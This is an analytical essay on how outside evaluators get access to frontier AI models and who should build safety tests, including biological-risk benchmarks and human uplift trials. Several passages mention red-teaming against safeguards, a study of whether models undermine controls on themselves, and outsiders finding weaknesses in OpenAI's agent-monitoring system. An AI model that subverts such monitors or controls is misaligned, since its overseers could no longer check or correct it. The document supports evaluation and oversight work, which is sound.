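Evaluators often have little time for this tuning. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or repeat runs that failed. Organisations that already have finished tests therefore have an advantage, while an academic with a good new idea may have to wait for the public release. If evaluators get a longer window, the company may change the model again before releasing it.

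Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If they run private questions on a company's servers, the company may be able to read them and could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues that both sides need protection.

A good test may also be run too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. An outsider could have built a suitable test beforehand, but would have needed permission to run it on an unfinished model inside the company.

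### Permission to test

Even black-box testing may break a company's rules. Red-teamers try to get round a model's safeguards, which terms of service often forbid. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* notes that companies can restrict accounts and that many also block requests that might expose safety problems.

Researchers have proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test a company's models in good faith. The legal part is a promise not to sue them, and the technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported the idea, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Software security already has similar legal protections. One speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, described attacks that made a model reveal personal information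 from its training data, and others that stole parts of a working model. A company could easily mistake such attacks for crimes if it didn't know who was behind them.

The difficulty with a safe harbour is deciding who counts as a researcher. A company could leave out its critics if it made that decision itself, but letting anyone claim protection would also protect criminals. A company's promise also binds only the company, so it would not protect anyone from prosecution. METR and the government institutes already have agreements, so a safe harbour would probably help academics and independent researchers most. It would make their black-box testing safer but would not give them deeper access.

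### What evaluators receive now

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, similarly asks for "sufficient" access, and neither document spells out when an evaluator needs which kind. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
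|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including helpful-only versions and checkpoints; read its reasoning; switch off its classifiers | General description of training data, instructions given to the model, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see log-probabilities | Also internal evaluation methods and non-public settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
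| AL3 | Also see and change its internal workings | Also detailed training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

They think that the Code requires at least AL1 and that companies could already provide AL2. They worked from public information, so they may not have known about all the access that companies were giving. But they found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days of access.

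Some evaluators now have access for much longer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised something similar within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* then reported that, as late as 5 October, both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and its position in some talks seems to have softened by 8 October.

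A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR is free to question in public. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

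OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation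 with employees who are not on an approved list. The access still falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Few organisations could accept such an offer. Six people would be about a quarter of METR's technical staff. Reuters reported that the companies, which fear leaks to rivals, had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to individuals, METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators also need good security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

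Governments have a separate route to early access. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported in August 2024 that both companies had agreed to let the US institute, now CAISI, test new models before and after release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That maximum is close to the EU's 20 business days, but the actual period could be much shorter. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, so a company might hesitate to refuse even a voluntary request. The Information reported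 in early November that the administration would not release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell how long CAISI gets.

### METR's study of Anthropic's research

METR had already begun another study at Anthropic when the company made its September promise. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and computing, interviewed staff, and received test results for unreleased models. Outsiders could not have done the same study, because they didn't have the newest results.

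The main calculation used Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. METR divided the index's growth rate since October 2025 by its earlier growth rate and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work.

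Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers can therefore learn that METR, without much confidence, saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but they can't examine its reasons. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is the danger, but it also serves Anthropic's interests.

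### Does access produce evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure outside evaluators' new access produces useful results. Several of METR's experiences fit the claim in the title. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, flaws that access to the survey could not fix. In the later study, employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

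Evaluators may also be unable to publish what they learn inside a company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

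On the other hand, access has let outsiders find things they could hardly have found without it. METR's estimate of the acceleration in AI development was higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 times because it included newer, unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration. At OpenAI, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

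EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. OpenAI's engineers can repeat an attack on their monitoring system and see whether a fix works. Outside readers can't repeat METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. A regulator or second evaluator with permission to read the redacted parts could check the estimate without making those parts public.

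## How can an evaluation be matched to the right builder?

A government that wants a new evaluation has to weigh access to models against expertise, secrecy, cost, speed and independence. Thurnherr and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in an Oxford policy memo of January 2025. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied who audits other high-risk industries. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided evaluation work by whether a test concerns the AI system, its users or society. These two earlier works are mainly about who should run tests and judge the results, so only part of their advice applies to building evaluations.

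### Four ways to organise the work

The memo describes four arrangements:

- A government AI safety institute builds the test itself, perhaps with advice from weapons specialists in other departments. This keeps secrets inside government and company influence out, but it uses a lot of the institute's resources and gives outside evaluators no practice.
- The institute builds the test jointly with contractors. It gains rare skills and can still use classified information, though coordinating the work costs time and money.
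- An institute, a foundation or an AI company pays a third party to build the test independently. Several groups can try different ideas and replicate one another's work, but the government sees less of how each test came about and may miss its faults.
- An AI company builds the test, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The company has the expertise and can do the job cheaply, but it has an interest in a favourable result. A legal duty could cover particular tests, or make the company spend a share of its budget or computing on evaluation research.

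A third party's independence depends partly on who pays it. Adan and colleagues, who studied twelve African evaluation projects, treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. Some teams designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access behind them, and none of these teams had more than partial independence.

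### The criteria and the two-step sort

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing a builder. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, how sensitive the information is, how urgently someone needs the test, and whether the builder has good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it takes, what it costs, what technical skills it requires, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works. The abstract mentions nine criteria, and the ninth may be uncertainty about the risk, which the memo rates in its worked examples but leaves out of the list.

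The secrecy criterion rules out fewer builders than one might expect. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, because many biological tests can measure harmless skills such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. When a test depends on classified material, some private staff can get clearance, but large-scale private development is difficult, and impossible for the most sensitive material.

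The access criterion is stricter when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because the people building misuse tests then need to be able to fine-tune the model, as attackers will. According to the memo, weights can also leak, and it may sometimes be wise to test a closed model as if the company planned to publish its weights.

Matching an evaluation to a builder takes two steps. The first removes every candidate that couldn't build the test. The second compares the rest on speed, independence and how soon a public body would notice that a test didn't work. A builder needs more independence when preventing the harm is more important.

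An AI company can remain a candidate to build an evaluation, despite its conflict of interest, if the test is easy to check. Benchmarks are easy to check. Hand-tuned elicitation is harder, because a weak result may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the company didn't try very hard.

### The memo's three examples

The memo works through three examples. The first is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, run by testers with close to white-box access. The second is a human uplift study of whether a model helps people towards biological weapons using public information. The third is a test of cyber misuse, in which red-teamers with black-box access try to get help with hacking.

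| | Advanced bioweapons | Biological uplift | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the skills | High | High | Medium |
| Sensitivity of the information | Classified | Low | Medium |
| Special model access | Extensive | None | None |
| Possible harm to others | High | High | High |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium | High | High |
| Standardisation of the method | Low | Medium | Low |
| Recommended builder | Government institute | Funded third parties, and possibly AI companies under a legal duty | Funded third parties, and possibly AI companies under a legal duty |

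Possible harm is high in every column, so it can't explain why the recommendations differ. They differ almost entirely because of secrecy and model access. The uplift study and the hacking test get the same recommendation even though they need different skills and their methods are not equally standardised.

For the bioweapons test, the memo concludes that government institutes are capable and suitable. They can certainly use classified information and call on government weapons experts. Their access to closed models is more doubtful, because as of January 2026 no outside organisation was known to have run white-box tests on one. AI companies have that access but mostly lack the classified information. Applied strictly, the first step could therefore rule out every organisation.

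It is probably most practical to combine builders. The memo suggests that governments could require companies to share access with outsiders. For the most demanding evaluations, Stein and colleagues propose a team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the AI company. Such a team would have the secrets and the access, but the government would need to make sure the company's staff didn't steer the test.

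The uplift study needs specialists but no secret information. In the memo's main text, the choice of builder depends on how urgent the test is and how much the government wants to prevent the harm, but the appendix recommends paying several third parties. The memo also assumes that the study would be fairly cheap, which is doubtful if volunteers have to work in a real laboratory.

Experts on cyber misuse work both inside and outside government, and most of the information isn't classified. An institute could presumably build this test too. The memo seems to prefer outside builders because nobody is sure how the attacks would unfold, and several groups will think of more possibilities than one. This preference partly conflicts with the memo's criterion that governments should play a bigger role when the harm is severe and private builders have other incentives, although paying for the work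 gives a government some influence.

### How other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, ratings of financial securities, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

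They rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors, scored as 1, 2 or 3. Most ratings rest on rough substitutes for the thing itself. Salaries stand in for the rarity of auditors' skills, for example, and the number of Google News results stands in for public concern. Aviation received three high and four medium ratings, so its average is

(3 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 7 ≈ 2.4

Radio devices averaged only 1.4. The study then ranked the industries by how involved public bodies are in developing audits and in collecting and judging evidence. Regulators are heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

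Public bodies tended to be more involved in audits with high "criticality", which combines possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking a company's claims. They were also more involved in concentrated markets, where a regulator has fewer companies to inspect.

The paper turns these findings into a three-step logic:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical one needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
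2. Work out who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Private auditors can handle large numbers of audits if these don't involve sensitive information.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits the answers.

The distinction between appointed and hired auditors is useful for AI. A private evaluator has less reason to be lenient if a public body appoints it than if the developer chooses it and may hire it again. But public appointment adds paperwork and delay.

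Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in evaluations that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and need more than black-box access. They think private firms could run benchmark tests and audit companies' governance and security, all under public oversight. They kept this advice in the August 2025 revision of their paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar split, in which security-cleared public auditors handle critical risks and private auditors handle high-volume, low-risk work.

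Stein and colleagues use criticality mainly to decide who collects and judges the evidence, and less to decide who builds the test. They expect every type of auditor to help develop AI audits, so a government could follow their advice and still run a test built by a university.

### How many public staff would this take?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU may need hundreds of public employees to audit AI. They divided the number of public auditing staff in each industry by its revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. US aviation has about 1,800 such staff for $63 billion of revenue, or 29 per billion, which would mean about 720 people for AI.

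The paper's estimates differ widely when it scales from other industries: 600 to 900 people from aviation, 100 to 200 from medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 from nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear estimate starts from only about 40 employees and grows because the American market for protecting nuclear plants from hackers is so small.

The staffing estimate also rises with the AI industry's revenue. If revenue were ten times as high, the estimate would be too, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue may not track the demand for audits and call their figures a first, simplistic estimate.

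Eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits also estimated how much labour each kind of audit would take. If the risks turned out to be critical, they estimated that running or judging an automated benchmark would take one to three people for a week. Red-teaming by weapons experts and a study of how people interact with the model would each take 10 to 100 people for a month. These figures are for a single new model or major update, so a body that wants to examine several models a year in depth could plausibly need hundreds of staff.

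The scaled figures leave out staff who develop audits, because the data on other regulators didn't cover them. A government that wanted to build its own tests would therefore need more people than the method implies. The UK's AI Security Institute has to develop audits as well as do the work the figures cover.

### Dividing the work by layer

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort evaluations into three layers. Capability tests examine the AI system by itself, human-interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and systemic-impact tests examine its effects on institutions, the economy or public life. For misinformation, a capability test might count a model's factual errors, an interaction test might check whether users believe them, and a systemic test might check whether trust in the media falls.

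Model developers should have the main responsibility for capability tests, because they know their systems best and have the most control over them. Companies that build applications on a model are best placed to study how people interact with it, partly because they hold data on how customers use the product. Governments, civic groups and other outside parties are often best placed to study systemic effects, which can take years to appear. Studying these effects may also require knowledge of a field such as finance or public health.

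In practice, one organisation can be responsible for more than one layer. OpenAI makes both its models and ChatGPT, so it would be mainly responsible for two of the three. A smaller firm that builds an application on someone else's model may lack information that the model's developer has, which is the problem Kalkar and colleagues raised. Outside parties may lack the usage records they need to study effects on society.

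Weidinger and colleagues think that people other than the developers should also test AI systems. They distinguish evaluations that guide development from evaluations that assure others that a system is safe. If a company runs the same test repeatedly, its engineers will tend to optimise for the score, and the score will stop being good evidence of safety. They therefore recommend that developers should not be able to see or work out what is in the assurance tests, and that the people who evaluate a system should not be the people who develop it.

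Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation always involves value judgements, because someone has to decide which harms to measure and what counts as good performance. The choice of builder therefore matters even when several candidates are equally skilled. A team may write an excellent test and still leave out a group of people it didn't think of. Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria cover expertise and conflicts of interest, but not whose idea of harm the test will use.

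### Where the three approaches disagree

Weidinger and colleagues make the developer mainly responsible for capability tests, while Thurnherr and colleagues treat the developer's conflict of interest as a reason for caution. These views conflict less than they seem to. A company should test its own model during development despite its bias, but a government that has to decide whether the model is safe can ask for a test that someone else built.

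Stein and colleagues' framework and the memo disagree more sharply about uncertain risks. In the framework, uncertainty is a reason for more public involvement. In the memo's examples, funded third parties build the tests with high uncertainty, and the one with medium uncertainty stays inside government. Both recommendations can be right because building tests and judging their results are different jobs. When nobody knows how an attack might work, it helps if several groups build different tests. It is still reasonable to want a public body to judge the results if they are hard to interpret and the possible harm is severe.

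The three works classify human uplift studies differently. The memo proposes paying third parties to build them. Under Weidinger and colleagues' definitions, they seem to be human-interaction tests, which would favour having the company behind the application build them. Stein and colleagues class them with systemic-impact tests, and their advice doesn't settle who should handle a study that concerns a critical risk but uses public information and ordinary access. The memo's proposal seems best for biological weapons, because although an application company knows a lot about its ordinary customers, a biosecurity group probably knows much more about what a would-be attacker would find difficult.

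### How far can a government rely on these procedures?

The memo's criteria are not weighted, which is a serious problem when a risk is both urgent and severe. Urgency is a reason to choose the fastest builder, often the AI company, while severity is a reason to choose a builder with no stake in the result. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't detailed enough to serve as an algorithm, and offer it as a way to make decisions more systematic. A government whose own experts could quickly verify the company's test could sometimes avoid the choice by using that test at once and paying an independent group to build a replacement.

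Stein and colleagues show who audits other industries but not whether the audits work. They assume that a regime will be effective if the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's conditions. This assumption is reasonable, but a regulator may also do most of the inspecting because of an old political bargain, and they acknowledge that politics and history shape these regimes. They call their cut-offs between low, medium and high "somewhat arbitrary", and with only nine industries, moving a few of them could change the pattern.

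The ratings also don't establish where AI belongs, because its average could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9. At 1.7, AI would rank just below cybersecurity for power grids, where private auditors do much of the work, and at 2.9 it would rank above nuclear cybersecurity. Even the rating for public concern is unclear. It is high in the main text and medium in the appendix, though both ratings are based on Google News results.

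Some ratings are probably also out of date. In 2024 Stein and colleagues saw few legal restrictions on sharing information about AI models, though they expected more. The US administration has since stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Outside access has changed too. METR now has six people working inside Anthropic, so it would pass the memo's first step for tests it could not have built in January 2025. Thurnherr and colleagues anticipated this kind of change and advised public bodies to keep reviewing the criteria.

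The agreement between the memo and Stein and colleagues' paper is weaker support than it might seem, because Merlin Stein, Robert Trager and Amin Oueslati worked on both and the memo adapts the paper's earlier framework. The memo's 15 authors also include people from SecureBio, Apollo Research and the UK institute, all of which could receive work under its recommendations, though the memo states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point.

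Choosing one builder for an entire test may be a mistake. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Some of them wanted AI developers to produce the baseline risk models, which describe how a system could lead to harm, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend them. The same split could work for an evaluation, with the company supplying what it knows about its system and an outsider looking for gaps and writing the tasks. The paper also warns against letting an organisation sell services to a developer and later audit it. This rule is sensible but would be hard to apply strictly, because SecureBio, for example, both licenses tests to AI companies and reviews part of an Anthropic risk report.

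Many governments would struggle to find a suitable builder in their own country. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that all the specialised outside auditors of leading AI models were in the US and the UK. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that companies in these jurisdictions mostly check themselves, and that any independent checks come at certification, not during development. A few governments may be starting to build their own capacity. For instance, Canada's national research council recently advertised for a frontier-model evaluation function.

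Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies could build and run the most critical tests on behalf of other institutes. This would avoid duplicated work and make access easier to arrange, but other countries would depend on the institutes running the tests. Adan and colleagues found that in the three published joint exercises among government institutes, those that led each exercise also ran the models. A partner that only contributes tasks may get a test that suits its language and local crimes but be unable to repeat it when the next model comes out. Before agreeing to such an arrangement, a government should ask for the software, computing and model access to run the test itself.

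## Who can build tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks?

Nonprofits, think tanks and companies have built most of the published tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, apparently without classified information. Questions about laboratory skill require specialists. Studies of how much AI helps people require volunteers, ethics approval and sometimes a laboratory. Only tests that cover how weapons work have to involve the government. Thurnherr and colleagues assigned their most dangerous example, a test of AI help with advanced bioweapons, to a government institute because it needs classified information.

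### Questions about laboratory skill

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot a virology experiment. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SecureBio built the test with researchers from MIT, the Center for AI Safety and the Federal University of ABC in Brazil. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies, supported the work.

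The questions often combine text with images, and many depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the lab and seldom write down. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that the builders wanted practically relevant questions whose answers nobody could find on the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements and the model must pick out all the correct ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with 4 statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with 10.

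Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did better than 94% of them.

The experts' low score may reflect disagreement about the answers as well as the difficulty of the questions. Seth Donoughe, writing as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, says in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that its research has found scientists overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. A test builder therefore needs enough specialists to check each question as well as write it, and SecureBio has a large network of them.

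In an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg compared the virology test with two others that AI companies often use. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Many of them read like a science quiz, possibly because the builders mainly wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, covers ordinary research tasks, including finding errors inserted into published protocols. A common objection is that invented errors may not resemble real ones, and Ho and Berg add that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

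Ho and Berg conclude that the virology test is much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. That seems right, although three SecureBio researchers gave them feedback on the article. By June 2025 models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench but not the virology test. They argue that a low score on any of these tests is a good sign that a model adds little danger, while a high score is ambiguous because written questions leave out so much of real laboratory work.

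### Agents that use biological software

Some dangerous work would require specialist software as well as knowledge. Biologists use AI tools that predict how proteins behave or design new ones, and developers have released more than 1,100 such tools since 2019. Running them normally takes expertise. RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI agents could remove the need for that expertise. The study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), gave seven leading models two kinds of task.

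In the first kind of task, the models had to choose a suitable tool for a job. Many scored around 80% when the question described what the tool should do. All seven did worse when the question described a research scenario and they had to work out what kind of tool was needed. In the second kind of task, agents had to navigate the code of two tools and carry out basic operations. They often succeeded, but most couldn't do so every time. Prompts with more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to guess what an agent needs to be told.

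The closed models often refused to answer, or a filter blocked the request, especially when a task looked risky. RAND could build the test without help from the AI companies, but it would need helpful-only versions without filters to measure the closed models properly.

RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, including money from Coefficient Giving.

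CSIS wants CAISI to test biological design tools too, including non-commercial ones. This would be a good use of public money. An AI company has an obvious reason to pay for tests of its own chatbot, but a university that releases a free protein model may not have the budget or staff to test it for misuse. There are so many tools that CAISI would have to choose a few of the most capable ones.

### When models outgrow the question writers

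Donoughe argues that experts can't keep writing and checking test questions once models outperform the best scientists, because nobody could reliably answer harder ones.

SecureBio has put off the problem by building harder tests. The problems in World Class Biology often depend on unpublished insights, and experts score under 15%. On ABC-Bench, biologists with PhDs averaged 24%, and leading models matched or beat them. SecureBio checked part of this result in a laboratory, where a robot followed an AI-generated protocol and assembled DNA. A successor to the virology test is also on the way.

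To test models that outperform every expert, Donoughe suggests tasks that people can't do but can check, such as predicting the outcome of an original experiment. The test builder runs the experiment and compares the result with the prediction. SecureBio is working on tests like this, and Donoughe calls the early results promising.

Basing tests on new experimental results would change who can build them. SecureBio could write its virology questions with a group of specialists and a computer, but producing new results requires laboratories. Universities and biotechnology companies regularly produce unpublished results, so they could become important suppliers even if they never design a test themselves.

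The approach doesn't work for new ideas, theories or research directions, because their value may take years to emerge. Donoughe thinks the most consequential science falls into this category. This limitation also makes it hard to test whether a model can replace a rare expert, since much of that expert's value lies in judgement.

### Studies with volunteers

A human uplift study measures what people achieve with a model's help, which avoids some of these problems. Thurnherr and colleagues assumed such a study would be fairly cheap and need no special access to the model. Two studies published in 2026 suggest that this is roughly true for studies of computer-based work but not for studies of laboratory work.

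Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, ran the computer-based study. They gave tasks from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with several leading models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

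Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. AI brought no measurable benefit in one long virology task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add, and had accidentally omitted part of the instructions. Almost 90% of the people with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

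The study was probably quite cheap to build because its parts already existed. SecureBio had several of the benchmarks, Scale AI had a platform that gave people access to many models, and the UK AI Security Institute's free software ran the written tests on the models alone. Most of the people who answered the written questions were Scale AI staff or other in-person workers on hourly pay. The savings made the results somewhat less reliable, because only ten people produced the written results, everyone knew whether they had access to AI, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some people in the group without AI had used it anyway.

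*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, which has the precautions needed for moderately hazardous biological material. The study lasted eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

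The volunteers worked alone on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave the volunteers goals and safety training but no protocols, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them so the people measuring the results couldn't tell who had used AI.

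The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to show any effect. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that gap too (P = 0.059). They also got further through the tasks. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and a higher share of people with AI completed the step in 21 of them.

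After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does.

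The trial was too small for its main question because the tasks proved harder than anyone had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, with a 5% one-sided chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, is

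*n* ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The planned rates give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues aimed for. With the actual rate of 6.6% for the internet group, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would have taken about 350 people per group, or 700 altogether.

The 153 volunteers in the actual trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, before bonuses, staff, equipment and the laboratory. The 700-person version would cost about $2 million in pay. Ho and Berg suggest repeating laboratory studies every six months or so to keep up with new models. Paying volunteers for two of the larger trials a year would use about 40% of CAISI's $10 million budget.

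The trial also needed a lot of outside help. An ethics board approved it, another committee oversaw biological safety, and an advisory board with experts in virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing. The Frontier Model Forum, the charity Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation provided grants. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. SecureBio, RAND, Johns Hopkins University and six technology companies helped with the design or the daily work.

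The models ran without their safety classifiers, which ordinary customers can't switch off, so the trial probably needed the AI companies' cooperation, contrary to the memo's assumption about access. A university with a suitable laboratory could run a similar trial, but it would need a large grant and either an agreement with at least one AI company or open-weight models.

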